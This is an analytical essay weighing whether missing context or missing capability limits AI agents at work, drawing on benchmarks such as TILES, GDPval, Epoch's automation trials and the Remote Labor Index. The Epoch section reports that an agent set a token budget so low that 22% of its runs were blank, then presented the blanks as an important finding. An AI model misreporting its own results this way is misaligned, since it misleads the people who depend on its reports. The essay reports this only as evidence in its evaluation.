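Lack of access to information is the simplest case. *Continual Learning Bench* (Asawa, Glaze and colleagues, 2026) has agents answer questions about an unfamiliar database that stores prices in cents for electronics and in dollars for other goods. No model, however intelligent, could know this in advance, but a one-sentence note would explain it.

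Adding information doesn't help when the agent already has the fact and doesn't use it. In one test from *TILES* (2026), an agent scored about 6 out of 100 because a broad finance document outranked the relevant notes in its search, and about 72 once the researchers moved the notes to a separate topic. *AutoOnboarder* (Arora and Liu, 2026) cites an experiment with artificial patient records in which leading models flagged errors 91% of the time when asked directly. When the same models had to fill in an insurance form through a web browser, they flagged less than 0.5% and submitted the faulty forms. The direct question told them to look for an error, so the harness may not explain the whole gap. But the facts were available both times, so the failure seems more like carelessness than a lack of information.

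A better search tool might have fixed the problem in *TILES* without any change to the model. The failure still reasonably counts as a lack of capability in the agent, because an employer uses the model and its harness together. Supplying more text can also make an agent perform worse. Bakal cites one study in which files describing a software project cut agents' running time by 28%, and another in which such files lowered agents' success rate and raised costs by more than 20%.

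Knowledge that exists only in people's heads is harder to classify. The economist Friedrich Hayek argued in 1945 that central planners could never gather all the knowledge an economy depends on, because much of it concerns particular times and places and is spread among the people there. The philosopher Michael Polanyi wrote about tacit knowledge, which people may be unable to state even when asked. The administrator who remembers an exception for one office has local knowledge but can state it in a sentence. If the agent could have messaged her and didn't, it lacked the ability or the inclination to ask. An experienced lawyer's sense that an opponent is bluffing may be impossible to write down, so a newcomer has to learn it from examples and practice. An agent that has seen no examples lacks context, but if it has seen as many as a good trainee and learned nothing from them, it lacks capability.

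The economists Erik Brynjolfsson and Zoë Hitzig argue that AI weakens Hayek's point because it can record and process much more of this knowledge. cpwalker, in *Context Engineering*, replies that recording it well is expensive and loses information. The example is a start-up that accepted risky contract terms for three years to win business. A model given every contract would treat those terms as the company's standards, and only people who were there know that they were concessions. cpwalker works in legal AI, where preparing such information is part of the job, and so has some interest in presenting it as important. The example also shows that some knowledge that looks tacit is easy to write down, such as "Ignore the contracts from the first three years", once somebody realises that the model needs it.

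Capability is what an agent can do when it has permission to act, so a lack of authority isn't a lack of capability. Barres and colleagues mention a nurse who can't give a routine dose until a doctor has ordered it and a pharmacist has checked it. An agent in the nurse's position is missing context if it doesn't know whose approval it needs, since decision rights are part of organisational context. If it knows and is still waiting for the pharmacist, neither more facts nor a better model will help, though the hospital could change the rule.

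### A brilliant new employee

A brilliant lawyer on her first day at a company may know more law than anyone else there, but she doesn't know which clients pay late, why the standard contract has an odd clause about storage, or whose objections the chief executive takes seriously. Six months later she does the job very well, although she is no more intelligent and knows only slightly more law. She has mostly gained context, so the comparison seems to support the context explanation.

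However, she gathered all this herself by asking questions, noticing which rules people ignored, remembering the answers and working out what she still didn't know. If an equally clever colleague had to ask again after six months who approves expenses, their manager would not blame a lack of information. Likewise, an agent may lack context because it lacks the capability to gather it.

Bakal describes agents and newly hired engineers as lacking the same context. That is accurate on the first day, but the engineer picks up context over weeks and months, even if the company's documentation stays bad. METR's time horizons don't capture this, because METR times people who are new to each task. An agent could match those people and still be far behind the lawyer after six months on the job.

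An agent's ignorance of a fact counts as a lack of capability only if the agent could have found that fact. The lawyer could attend meetings, read old emails and ask colleagues questions. An agent given only a short request and a folder of documents could do none of this, so a fair comparison has to account for the difference in access.

The same experiment can seem to support both explanations, even when the agent has access to the facts. *The Agent's First Day* (Fu, Mei et al., 2026) casts agents as interns who must find hidden clues by reading files and questioning simulated colleagues. On a set of hard tasks, human hints raised the average score of GPT-4o, by then an old model, from 0.24 to 0.83, while repeated attempts to learn from its own experience added only 0.04. This fits the context explanation, because the hints supplied what the agent lacked. But the agent could have found the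 clues itself, and the hints also simplified its planning, so some of the gain came from people doing part of the thinking.

Much of the disagreement is therefore about whether "capability" covers only using facts or also gathering and remembering them. The wider meaning seems better for judging whether an agent can replace an employee, because employers expect employees to do all three. If an agent can only use facts, the company has to pay somebody to write them down and keep them up to date, which reduces the agent's deployed value. This may matter little to a company that already has excellent records.

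### The continual-learning argument

The best-known case for the wider meaning is a June essay by the interviewer Dwarkesh Patel (Dwarkesh Podcast, 2025). Patel thinks people are useful mainly because they build up context, examine their own failures and make small improvements as they practise, and less because of their raw intelligence. Models don't improve in this way, so an employer is stuck with the abilities they start with. Patel thinks this, rather than stodgy management, is why large companies have been slow to transform their work with AI.

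Patel had spent more than a hundred hours building tools to tidy transcripts, choose clips and help write essays, and rated the models 5 out of 10 at these jobs. When he wrote an essay with a model and replaced its bad paragraphs with his own, it began to make good suggestions after about four paragraphs. By the next session it had lost everything it had learned about his style. (GPT-5's score of zero for long-term memory storage in the ten-domain test reflects the same weakness.)

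Patel argues that keeping written notes would not solve this. He compares it to teaching the saxophone by letting a student make one attempt, sending her away at the first mistake and writing down what went wrong for the next student. No student would learn to play by reading the notes, however good they became. Patel predicted that if AI progress stopped, less than a quarter of white-collar employment would disappear. He gave even odds that by 2032 an AI video editor could, after six months, understand his channel as well as a person would.

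Patel's saxophone analogy is strongest for physical skills, but much office work consists of text. His best evidence from office work is that a coding agent sometimes reversed an improvement they had made together, because its summary of the session left out the reason for the change. A fuller summary would have prevented that. His argument therefore depends on how much of a job resembles playing the saxophone and how much consists of reasons that somebody could have written down.

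In a reply on Interconnects, Nathan Lambert called continual learning "a systems problem rather than a learning problem". He knew of nobody who had put all the relevant context of their job into a form that a model could easily read. All the writing on Interconnects would come to about 500,000 tokens (the chunks in which models read text) and would fit into an existing context window, but he had never tried putting it in one. He expected that by 2027 models with better access to people's records would seem to adapt rapidly.

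If a job produces 30,000 tokens of relevant text a day, six months of work (125 working days) produces 3.75 million tokens, while a context window of one million holds about 33 days' worth. *Prosaic Continual Learning* suggests combining long windows with good summaries and detailed documentation, which might work as well as learning on the job without changing the model's weights. Dario Amodei also doubts that human-style learning is necessary. According to *On Dwarkesh Patel's 2026 Podcast With Dario Amodei* (2026), he places models' learning from text in the window somewhere between people's short-term and long-term learning.

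Ryan Greenblatt, an AI safety researcher, gave a different reply in the comments on Patel's essay. He thinks models could learn on the job through reinforcement learning, which rewards good results, much as people learn from noticing what went well. Models are worse than people at judging their own work and learn less from each example, but he regards these as differences of degree. He also thought most useful tasks were beyond models for other reasons, since coding agents at the time couldn't match a person given three hours. They have long since done so, so the comparison no longer supports his point. That makes Patel's question more pressing, because models that can do several days' work on a well-specified task still have to learn what a particular employer wants.

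Patel wrote in *Dwarkesh Patel's thoughts on AI progress (Dec 2025)* (2025) that AI companies would probably release something they called continual learning within a year, but that human-level continual learning might take another five to ten years. He also noted that developers were paying to teach models particular skills, such as using Excel, which would be pointless if the models could soon learn them on the job.

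Experiments since then support parts of both positions. Asawa and colleagues measure how much a system gains from experience by running it twice, once with its history and once starting afresh on every problem:

gain = (R_history − R_fresh) / (R_max − R_fresh)

Here R_history and R_fresh are the average scores from the two runs, and R_max is the highest possible score. A system that improved from 40 to 55 out of 100 would have a gain of 15/60, or 25%. The best system tested, Claude Sonnet 4.6 with its whole history in the context window, gained 25.4% and beat systems designed to manage memory. The same model with a notepad gained 18.2%. The success of simply keeping the whole history in context fits Lambert's view that models mostly need more context, but Patel could point out that even the best system achieved only a quarter of the possible improvement.

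*Continual Learning Exam* (2026) gives agents 120 series of professional assignments, each with five levels that build on earlier work. The models' weights stay fixed, but the agents can keep notes and skills. The best system passed 47.7% of levels and finished 23.3% of the series. These figures don't measure learning alone, because an agent may fail a level that would be too hard for it even with a perfect memory.

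Whether written notes are enough seems to depend on what the agent has to learn. *Learning on the Job* (2026) found that the experience one model recorded was still useful to another model, so at least some experience can be passed on in writing. An organisation can give such notes to any agent as context, though writing good ones still takes capability. *When Does Continual Learning Require Learning* (2026) found that methods which change only a model's instructions were insufficient in most settings. One method quickly improved a model's answers to financial questions, but nearly all the improvement disappeared after the model moved on to biology. The model was small, and larger ones may do better with instructions alone.

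### Three tests

Researchers can test whether missing context explains an agent's failures by keeping the model fixed and comparing three conditions. The agent either can't get the facts, can find them in files or by asking colleagues, or receives them directly. The second condition tests whether it can gather context for itself, as a new employee must. Suppose an agent scores 20 out of 100 when it can't get the facts, 35 when it can look for them and 80 when it receives them. The 45 points between 35 and 80 measure how much it loses by having to find the facts itself, and the 20 points between 80 and 100 can't be due to missing facts. *Do Enterprise Systems Need Learned World Models?* (2026) uses a similar control. It gives an agent that can look things up the same starting information as the systems it is compared with, so any improvement must come from what the agent finds and how it uses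 it.

The facts must not include the answer or a plan for reaching it, as the hints given to GPT-4o did. Researchers also need to repeat the whole procedure, because a single run could make almost any change look helpful. Arora and Liu had a coding agent adapt another agent to the insurance forms three times from the same examples, and the three versions scored 32%, 50% and 20%.

Evaluators can test for missing capability the opposite way, by keeping the context fixed and varying the model. Every model gets the same files, tools and permissions, and the files preferably contain facts too private to have been in any model's training data. If a stronger model does much better, capability was limiting the weaker one. If all the models fail in the same places, the files may lack something, though the models could also share a weakness. The harness needs checking too, since one built for a particular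 model can put the others at a disadvantage.

Finding out whether the two gains depend on each other then requires testing each model with and without the facts. The scores below are invented.

| | Without the facts | With the facts | Gain from context |
|---|---|---|---|
| Weaker model | 20 | 30 | 10 |
| Stronger model | 25 | 70 | 45 |
| Gain from the stronger model | 5 | 40 | |

If the gains were independent, the stronger model with the facts would score 35, which is 20 plus 10 plus 5. It scores 70 because it can use facts that the weaker model can't. The total improvement is 50 points, but the share credited to context depends on which change comes first. A company would credit the facts with 10 points if it added them first, but with 45 if it bought the stronger model first. *Where Should LLM Agents Adapt at Test Time?* (2026) gives some reason to expect this pattern, since its results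 suggest that further training can improve how agents use retained experience.

A stronger model might instead gain little from the documents, because it could work out most of their contents for itself. A company could then pay for either the better model or better documentation, but would get little extra from paying for both.

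## Evidence that missing context is the main limit

In *Context is All Your Company Needs*, Boyer (2026) argues that models are already good enough for the vast majority of knowledge work and that "the bottleneck is context". Boyer runs Zeffy, a financial start-up with 40 staff. A context window of a million tokens holds about 3,000 pages, far less than even a small company's emails, contracts and meeting notes, so each request can include only a selection of them. Zeffy has moved information out of specialised programs into plain files that agents can read. It also records its meetings and is testing an agent that asks whoever wrote an important document why they chose a particular target.

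Larger companies say much the same. When OpenAI launched Frontier, a platform for running agents, in February 2026, it said that companies are slowed down by how they build and run agents, and that the obstacle "isn't model intelligence". Box's *Context* (2026) reports that 96% of organisations think it important for agents to have access to company content, but only 36% have connected it. Foundation Capital's *The case for context graphs*, an interview with the head of Box, is about missing "decision traces", or records of why people made their decisions. For example, a company's software may store the discount a customer got but not who approved it or what precedent they followed.

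Many of those who make this claim would profit from it. Frontier gives agents shared context, Box sells software for managing documents, and Foundation Capital is a venture investor. Boyer's essay appeared on an investor's website. They may still be right, because people who believed the claim would build such products. A more serious problem is that Boyer says people who disagree have almost always given the model the wrong context. If every failure counts as missing context, no failure can be evidence against the claim. Testing the claim requires giving the same model the missing facts and measuring what changes.

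### The TILES experiment

*TILES*, a November 2026 benchmark from the software company Tessera Labs, does this for projects that move a company from an old version of SAP's business software to a new one. Such a project typically involves about a hundred systems and more than a million lines of the company's own code, much of it undocumented. The benchmark's 42 tasks include checking code, matching records between systems and writing tests.

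Each of five models attempted every task five times in each of three configurations. In the first, the model got only the task and any attached material. In the second, called retrieval, it also got the 25 best-matching passages from a curated collection of notes about the customer's systems and SAP in general. In the third, an agent searched one part of the same collection and wrote its answer in several steps. Answers were marked against a rubric, a list of separately scored requirements. Three other models voted on whether open-ended answers met each requirement.

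Retrieval raised the average score from 58.3% to 87.2%, a gain of 28.9 points, and the agent gained 26.6. The researchers had also labelled each task by where its answer could be found. (The 63% in the table is not in the paper but follows from its other averages.)

| Where the answer is | Tasks | Example | Score without context | Gain from retrieval |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Only in the customer's systems | 14 | Match a field in one system to a field in another | about 23% | 64.3 points |
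| In public documentation | 17 | Explain how SAP's standard sales tables relate | about 63% | 18.1 points |
| In the prompt | 11 | Clean up badly formed rows in a supplied table | about 96% | 0.5 points |

Context helped most where the model couldn't have known the answer, less where it might have learned it from public text, and hardly at all where nothing was missing. This pattern is better evidence than the average gain, which depends on the mix of tasks. The 14 private tasks produced about three-quarters of the total gain, so a benchmark with fewer of them would have made context look less important.

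The researchers use the last group to rule out a grader preference for longer answers. This check is weak because models already scored about 96% on those tasks and could have gained only about 4 points. The large difference between the private and public tasks is more convincing.

In one example, a customer's old program records goods movements by writing directly to a table called MSEG. In the new version of SAP, MSEG only displays data held elsewhere, so the program's entries are lost without an error message. A model can explain the code correctly and still miss the problem, because nothing in the code shows that MSEG has changed. Given the relevant notes from SAP, the same model identifies the problem and proposes a fix.

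### The gap between strong and weak models

The TILES scores also show how much a better model was worth with and without context:

| | Without context | With retrieval | Gain from context |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Haiku 4.5 (weakest) | 43.7 | 81.9 | 38.2 |
| Claude Opus 4.8 (strongest) | 65.9 | 90.3 | 24.4 |
| Gain from the stronger model | 22.2 | 8.4 | |

Haiku with the notes easily beat Opus without them. Moving from Haiku without context to Opus with it adds 46.6 points. Context accounts for more than half of that gain in either order, contributing 38.2 points (82%) if a company adds it first and 24.4 (52%) if the company buys the better model first. Here the two improvements partly replace each other, unlike in the earlier invented example, where only the stronger model could make good use of the facts.

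The gap between Haiku and Opus narrowed from 22.2 points without context to 8.4 with it, partly because scores cannot exceed 100%. If Opus had gained as much as Haiku, it would have scored 104.1%. Haiku lost 56.3 points without context and 18.1 with it, while Opus lost 34.1 and 9.7. Haiku therefore lost 1.7 times as many points as Opus without context, and 1.9 times as many with it. The TILES researchers conclude that the choice of model matters far less than context. Context did change scores by more points than the choice of model did, but Opus still made only about half as many mistakes as Haiku when both had context.

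Retrieval also left some problems unsolved. With retrieval, the averages in the first table combine to about 87% on private tasks but only about 81% on public ones. Secret facts can't explain the remaining mistakes on public tasks, though the search may have failed to find the right passages. On tasks involving SAP's programming language, the average rose only from 61.8% to 69.6%, and Opus barely improved. On one group of data-modelling tasks, retrieval lowered Opus's score from 98.8% to 90.8%, perhaps because the extra passages distracted a model that already knew the answers.

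### How far the TILES result extends

In some tasks, retrieval nearly gave models the answer, most clearly in those that involved predicting values in tables. Without context, four of the five models scored 33.3%, the score they would get by solving only the two of six tasks that needed no outside information. With retrieval, every model scored 100%. The notes also directly answered the three private tasks on matching records between systems. A fair test of context should supply the facts without the solution, but the two are the same for a question such as "which field corresponds to this one?"

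TILES is therefore good evidence about facts that somebody has already written down but the model can't access, and much weaker evidence about facts that an employee would have to gather from colleagues. SAP specialists wrote some of the notes, and each entry states one piece of knowledge, when it applies and where it came from. The specialists had therefore already done much of the work that Boyer's customers or colleagues would have to do first. The experiment doesn't measure how much effort this took, or how well the models would have done with the company's ordinary, disorganised documents.

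All 42 tasks also come from a single customer, so another company's results could be quite different. Tessera Labs built the benchmark, the rubrics and the system under test, and it sells the system. It took some precautions. The people who wrote the notes did not write the benchmark, and the search left out a set of files in which a model had analysed the benchmark's own tasks. But the researchers re-ran three of the agent's tasks after fixing problems that its first results had revealed, and outsiders cannot repeat the experiment because the tasks contain confidential data.

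### Anthropic's comparison of inputs and outputs

Appel, McCrory and colleagues (2025), in *The Anthropic Economic Index report*, looked for signs of missing context across a much wider range of work. They took a million requests that businesses and developers had sent to Claude through Anthropic's programming interface in August 2025, and matched them to about 2,000 tasks from the American government's catalogue of occupations. For each task, they compared the average length of what customers sent with the average length of what Claude wrote. The line they fitted has the form

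ln(output) = constant + 0.38 × ln(input)

The 0.38 is an elasticity, meaning that tasks with 1% more input had, on average, 0.38% more output. Tasks with twice the input had about 30% more output.

Appel and colleagues conclude from this figure that complex uses might be "constrained more by access to information than on underlying model capabilities". They argue that customers pay for every token they send, and so have a reason to send only what the task requires, and that longer outputs tend to come from more complex tasks. If complex tasks need long inputs, a company that can't collect the necessary information will struggle to use AI for them.

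They argue that a program's code usually sits in one place where a model can read it, while a sales strategy for an important client may depend on what account managers remember. Computing and mathematical tasks made up 44% of the requests, which fits this argument. But models are also unusually good at programming, so their capability could also explain the high share.

Output length is a poor measure of complexity. A one-line diagnosis based on a hundred-page medical file is harder to produce than a long catalogue of product descriptions. Appel and colleagues admit that length doesn't capture every kind of complexity. To support using it, they showed Claude examples of tasks with short, medium and long outputs and asked for a summary, which associated length with complexity.

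They also say that complex tasks require "disproportionately more context", which the elasticity doesn't show. It is tempting to read the line backwards and conclude that twice the output requires about six times the input. That would be reasonable if the tasks lay close to the line, but they are widely scattered, and differences in input length account for only 29% of the variation in output length (R² = 0.294). For an ordinary straight-line fit, the slope for predicting input from output is R² divided by the original slope:

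0.294 / 0.382 = 0.77

Tasks with outputs twice as long had inputs only about 1.7 times as long on average.

Some of the input may be earlier messages rather than organisational context. Some requests came from the middle of a longer exchange, and a program normally resends the earlier messages each time, including the model's own replies. Appel and colleagues also note that some models perform worse with very long inputs. This limit on the models' capability could help explain why extra input yields so little extra output.

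The data include only requests that customers sent, so they leave out tasks that companies gave up on, whether because the company lacked the information or because Claude wasn't good enough. The analysis makes missing context a plausible limit on complex work, but it can't show that context matters more than capability.

### GDPval with shorter requests

An OpenAI experiment in *GDPval* (Patwardhan, Dias and colleagues, 2025) comes closer to testing the cause, because it removed information while keeping the model the same. GDPval normally gives a model a detailed request and the files it needs. The experiment cut the requests to an average of 42% of their original length by removing details such as where to find particular data in the attached files, how to approach the problem and how to format the result.

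Human experts judged GPT-5's work worse with the shorter requests, and the model had particular trouble working out the missing context. Patwardhan and colleagues show the size of the drop only in a chart. They also used an earlier version of the task set, so the result isn't comparable with GPT-5's main score of 39%.

The experiment doesn't show how much missing context and missing capability each contributed to the worse results, because the shortened requests left out two kinds of detail at once. The model couldn't know some details without being told, such as that the client wanted a two-page memo. A more capable model could have found others itself, such as which column of an attached spreadsheet was relevant. Patwardhan and colleagues also don't report how well professionals would have done with the same shortened requests. An accountant given an equally vague brief might have done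 worse work too, or might have found everything in the files.

It is also unclear whether the original or the shortened requests are closer to ordinary work. Experts said 89% of the original requests had about the level of detail they would expect in practice, and fewer than 3% had too much. The shortened requests may therefore have been vaguer than those most employees receive. But GDPval leaves out tasks that depend heavily on tacit knowledge or require people to talk to each other, and missing context would probably matter most in those tasks.

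A longer prompt can improve a model's work even if it adds no facts about the task. In another experiment, Patwardhan and colleagues raised GPT-5's score by five percentage points by giving it general instructions to check its work, look at its finished pages and avoid common formatting errors. An employer who saw a similar improvement after writing a longer request might credit the extra context when a reminder to be careful would have been enough.

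### The MIT report and its "95%"

The most widely quoted evidence from companies is *The GenAI Divide* (Challapally, Pease and colleagues, July 2025), a report from Project NANDA, a group at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology that develops software for connecting AI agents. The researchers interviewed representatives of 52 organisations, surveyed 153 senior leaders and reviewed more than 300 public AI projects. They reported that 95% of organisations were getting "zero return" from generative AI, and blamed tools that don't learn or adapt to the organisation.

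The figure comes from this comparison:

| | Investigated | Piloted | Successfully implemented |
|---|---|---|---|
| General-purpose models, such as ChatGPT | 80% | 50% | 40% |
| Tools for a particular task | 60% | 20% | 5% |

The 95% includes every organisation outside the 5% that succeeded with a task-specific tool, even the 80% that never tried one. Wiblin (2026) points out that a quarter of those that ran a pilot succeeded. The claim of "zero return" also conflicts with the finding that 40% of organisations successfully implemented a general-purpose model.

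The definition of success was demanding and rather vague. Users or executives had to say that a task-specific tool had caused a "marked and sustained" improvement in productivity or profit. A project that broke even would presumably count as a failure, and so might one that only produced returns a year later. Challapally and colleagues measured returns six months after the pilot and accept that this may be too soon for complicated systems.

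Futuriom's *Why We Don't Believe MIT NANDA's Weird AI Study* (2025) objects that the chart doesn't give its sample sizes or explain how the groups relate. Wiblin thinks the 5% comes from the 52 interviews, which would make it two or three companies. Those 52 were not a random sample, but even if they had been, and three had succeeded, the true rate could plausibly be anywhere from about 1% to 16%.

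Ordinary software projects often fail too. Goedecke cites one study that found an 84% failure rate for large changes to companies' IT, and another that found 61% overall and up to 98% for large, complex projects. A high failure rate by itself is therefore not evidence of a problem peculiar to AI, let alone of missing context. These studies define failure in different ways, so they can't show that AI projects do better.

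The report's evidence about causes is weaker still. When Challapally and colleagues asked people to rate common obstacles, unwillingness to adopt new tools came first and concerns about the quality of the model's output came second. They interpret the quality concerns as a complaint about missing context, because the same people were happy with ChatGPT in their own work. But one of their examples suggests a problem with the harness instead. A corporate lawyer's firm had spent $50,000 on a contract-analysis tool, but she found it rigid and preferred ChatGPT for drafting, although the vendor said both used the same underlying model.

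The same lawyer would not use ChatGPT for sensitive contracts because it forgot clients' preferences and repeated mistakes she had already corrected. This fits the report's conclusion that the problem is a lack of memory and learning. But forgetting a preference she has already explained is a failure of capability, so her experience could also support the view that continual learning is the main thing missing.

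Challapally and colleagues recommend software that remembers and adapts, and name NANDA as part of the solution. Wiblin says all four were developing or selling such agent systems and did not disclose the conflict of interest. He adds that the companies were using much weaker models than those available in 2026, so even a well-designed survey from that period would be weak evidence of what limits companies now.

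### Surveys that ask why projects failed

A newer survey seems to support the context explanation more directly. Tilo (2026), in *Why are your AI projects failing?*, describes results from Latch, a company that sells AI automation. Only 8% of respondents whose projects had fallen short said the technology wasn't capable enough. Latch attributes 57% of the cases to missing context by combining three other answers:

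| Main reason | Share |
|---|---|
| Information was inaccurate, incomplete or unavailable | 27% |
| The system didn't understand how people do the work | 17% |
| The system couldn't connect to existing business software | 13% |

Only the first answer is clearly about missing information. A system that doesn't understand the work may have lacked instructions or misunderstood good ones. A failed connection to business software can keep a system from getting facts or from acting on facts it already has. The share of respondents who clearly blame missing information is therefore closer to 27% than to 57%, though still larger than the 8% who blame capability.

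People's explanations of a failure are also unreliable, because few of them have tried a stronger model with the same files or the same model with better files. If they find that a contract was missing from the folder, they may blame that without asking whether a better model would have noticed the gap. They may also blame the model because they don't know that a fact was missing.

Latch's questions about documentation are more useful, because people can answer them from their own experience. Only 22% said their written instructions completely matched how they did the work, and 24% said exceptions or the need for human judgment were a barrier to further automation. These answers suggest much organisational context is missing from the files an agent would receive, but they don't show how well an agent would do with it.

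Not every survey puts missing context first. In one that Fortune (2025) reported, 31% of respondents named security and privacy, 23% the quality of output and 22% business processes that weren't ready for automation. More context would not remove the security concerns, and could add to them if a company gave its agents access to every document they might need. Jitterbit's *The State of Agentic AI & Automation*, which covers more than 1,500 businesses, lists continuing challenges that include data silos, older systems that are hard to integrate and balancing stakeholders' expectations. The first two can keep information from an agent, but Jitterbit, which sells software that connects business systems, also has an interest in how companies understand the problem.

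## Evidence that capability is the main limit

If models mainly lack capability, their work should fall short even when they have everything a competent person would need. TILES provides a little evidence of this, since the strongest model still lost about a tenth of the marks when it had the customer's notes. Other tests supply the materials from the start or give the agent access to them, so missing facts explain less of the failures.

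### Epoch's attempt to automate its own work

In February, the Epoch AI researcher Anson Ho tried to hand over part of his job to AI. The AI failed every task, though he forecast that this would change before the end of the decade. Epoch has since expanded the trial into a series, the Epoch Automation Reports. It gives models work that its staff do regularly and judges the results by the standards staff have to meet (Hong, Burnham and Bye, 2026, *We tried to automate Epoch*).

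Six models attempted 11 tasks in October. The tasks covered graphic design, short research reports, interactive data tools, research on AI data centres, and the design of research projects. Mantell and Stewart (2026) report in *The Epoch Brief* that each model had its own workspace and Google account, and about as much context as a new employee would get. Each model had one attempt at each task and no human help.

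Claude Fable 5.1 and GPT-6 Astra scored highest, meeting an average of 65% of the rubric items. At 100%, Epoch would be content to automate the task. Hong and colleagues warn against reading 65% as about two-thirds of the way to automation, because the models may have met the easier items and missed the hard ones. Epoch would have rejected or sent back every piece of this work if an employee had submitted it. In November Hong tested Fable 5.2, GPT-6.2 Astra and four other models, and again none met the standard.

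One of the October failures is hard to blame on missing context. Astra had to run a pilot experiment on other models and set a token budget, which limits how much text each model can produce. It set the budget so low that 22% of the runs ended without an answer, then reported the missing answers as an important finding about the models' abilities. A careful researcher who saw that many blanks would check the settings first, and that requires no knowledge of Epoch.

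In the other example, Fable 5.1 had many samples of Epoch's style but put so much information into its chart that the point was lost. An Epoch designer made a clean, simple chart for the same task.

Someone who thinks context is the main limit could reply that house style is context too. The samples showed finished charts, but not the drafts an editor had rejected or why. An Epoch designer has presumably heard many such reasons. If a page of written advice would have fixed the chart, the model was missing context.

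This reply is partly convincing, but a good trainee with the same samples would probably have noticed that Epoch's charts are uncluttered. Hong and colleagues list picking up patterns from examples as one of the things models did worse at. Leaving out unnecessary detail is also standard advice for any designer, not a custom specific to Epoch.

Missing organisational context also can't explain every gap between a model's judgment and an experienced person's, because it covers only what is particular to one organisation. A reasonable test is whether a competent outsider with the same materials would have made the same mistake. An outsider might well have used the wrong shade of blue, but probably wouldn't have mistaken blank answers for a discovery.

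Epoch's test is still harsher than the conditions a new employee would face in their first month. The employee could ask what the chart was for, show somebody a draft and correct it, whereas the models had to get everything right on the first attempt without help. The sample is also small, with eleven tasks from one research organisation.

Epoch removed one task, producing a basic chart, because Fable 5.1 now usually does it acceptably in one attempt. Epoch has partly automated that step in its daily work. This is evidence that models can learn enough of Epoch's standards for some tasks. Removing the task also means that the 65% comes only from tasks that models can't yet do.

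### Freelance projects with complete briefs

Unwritten house style matters less in freelance work, because freelancers are outsiders too. For *Remote Labor Index*, Mazeika, Gatti and colleagues (2025) collected 240 projects that professionals had already completed, mostly for clients on the freelance platform Upwork. The projects include architecture, product design, animation, audio production, game development and data analysis. The average project took a person 28.9 hours and cost $633, but the medians were 11.5 hours and $200.

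Each project consists of a written brief, the input files and a professional's finished work. The same professional supplied the brief and files, so Mazeika and colleagues believe these contain enough information to complete the work. They excluded projects that required talking to the client. An agent therefore starts with nearly everything the freelancer had.

The agent succeeds if human evaluators judge that its work satisfies the brief at least as well as the professional's and that a reasonable client would accept it. Mazeika and colleagues had tried detailed rubrics for each project, but found that work could meet every item and still fall below professional standards, especially in design. The work behind a rubric score like Epoch's 65% can have the same problem.

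The best agent in 2025, Manus, succeeded on 2.5% of the projects, or about six of them. GPT-5 managed 1.7%. Scale AI's *Remote Labor Index (RLI)*, a results page from the company that built the benchmark with the Center for AI Safety, gives the reasons why these early agents failed:

| Problem | Share of failures | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Poor quality | 45.6% | Childlike drawings or 3D models |
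| Incomplete work | 35.7% | A video that stops too early |
| Faulty files | 17.6% | A corrupt or empty file |
| Inconsistency | 14.8% | A house whose design changes from one view to the next |

The shares add up to more than 100% because some projects had several problems. A client's unstated preferences can't explain an empty file or a house that changes shape.

Missing context could explain some of the poor quality. The original freelancer may have exchanged messages with the client that never got into the brief, and may have known what that client liked. But the quality problems that the developers describe are mostly failures of craft. In one project, the agent had to redesign an engagement ring with a differently cut stone. The Center for AI Safety's *A Significant Increase in Digital Labor Automation* judged Fable 5's ring much better than earlier attempts but still unprofessional,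 because its prongs were crude and rounded. A jeweller would know how prongs should look, perhaps without being able to explain it fully, but this is knowledge of the trade that no company's files would have supplied.

### Better agents, same briefs

By July 2026, Fable 5 had reached 15.8%, compared with 8.3% for Claude Opus 4.8 and 6.3% for GPT-5.5. The best score had risen sixfold on the same briefs and files, which suggests that a lack of capability had held the earlier agents back. Newer models would probably do better.

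The increase comes from improvements to the harness as well as the models. The agents now had a full desktop with more than 30 professional programs, and up to 24 hours per project. A second agent reviewed each draft as a demanding client would and sent it back for changes. The spending limit rose from $30 per project at launch to $50, or $150 for Fable 5, which costs more per token. None of these changes gave the agents new information about the client, so they count as capability improvements in the broad sense that includes the harness.

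The Center for AI Safety found that agents' success rate stayed flat or rose slightly with the time a project took people, whereas on METR's tests agents failed more often on longer tasks. The agents it tested couldn't transcribe music, which a skilled musician can do quickly, but they could finish some digital art and programming projects in minutes that would take a person hours. An employer therefore can't tell from a project's length alone whether to give it to an agent.

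### What a 15.8% success rate is worth

Failed attempts can greatly reduce the savings from automation, depending on who pays for them. Mazeika and colleagues propose a measure called autoflation, the percentage by which AI reduces the cost of completing all the projects when each uses the cheapest method that works:

autoflation = 1 − Σ min(human cost, AI cost) / Σ human cost

If the AI fails at a project, the formula treats its cost as infinite and uses the human price instead, which leaves out the cost of the failed attempt. This would be right for a client who knew in advance which projects the AI would complete, but most clients have to pay for the attempt and then for someone to check it.

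The table uses invented costs of $60 per attempt and $40 per check, together with Fable 5's success rate and the benchmark's average human price of $633. It also relies on the assumption that the successful projects have the same average price as the rest.

| What the estimate includes | Saving |
|---|---|
| Human cost of the successful projects | 15.8% |
| Less the cost of successful attempts | 14.3% |
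| Less the cost of failed attempts too | 6.3% |
| Less the cost of checking everything | 0% |

An attempt generally saves money when the success rate multiplied by the human price exceeds the combined cost of the attempt and the check. At a human price of $633, that combined cost can be up to $100 with a 15.8% success rate, compared with only $16 at the 2.5% success rate of 2025.

A client could save much more by choosing projects carefully. The early successes were mostly in sound effects, logos, advertising images, written reports, data retrieval, and separating vocals from music. If an agent succeeded half the time on a $200 project, the client could again spend up to $100 on the attempt and the check. The table doesn't count the value a failed attempt may have as a first draft, although somebody would still have to find and fix its mistakes.

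Checking AI models' work is difficult to automate. The Center for AI Safety built an automated judge and adjusted it until it matched human verdicts on older models' projects. It then accepted 17.9% of GPT-5.5's projects, while people accepted 6.25%. A client who relied on the judge would have received bad work in at least 65% of the GPT-5.5 projects it accepted. It also accepted 18.8% of Opus 4.8's projects, while people accepted 8.3%.

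One of GPT-5.5's projects shows why checking work takes skill. The brief asked for a floor plan and realistic pictures of a redesigned bathroom. The agent submitted an attractive picture, but it came from an image generator, and the 3D model was malformed and had no surface textures. A judge would have to open the model in the right program and inspect it to discover this. An agent that can't use the program well enough to do the work may not be able to check the work either.

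### Looking for facts inside a company

Freelancers usually receive their files from the client, but employees often have to find their own. *WorkWorlds* (Hua and Lian, 2026) measured how much this matters by rebuilding a pharmaceutical company from records donated by a real one. An agent takes an employee's position on a particular date and sees only what that person could have seen. In some positions, this means 775 files.

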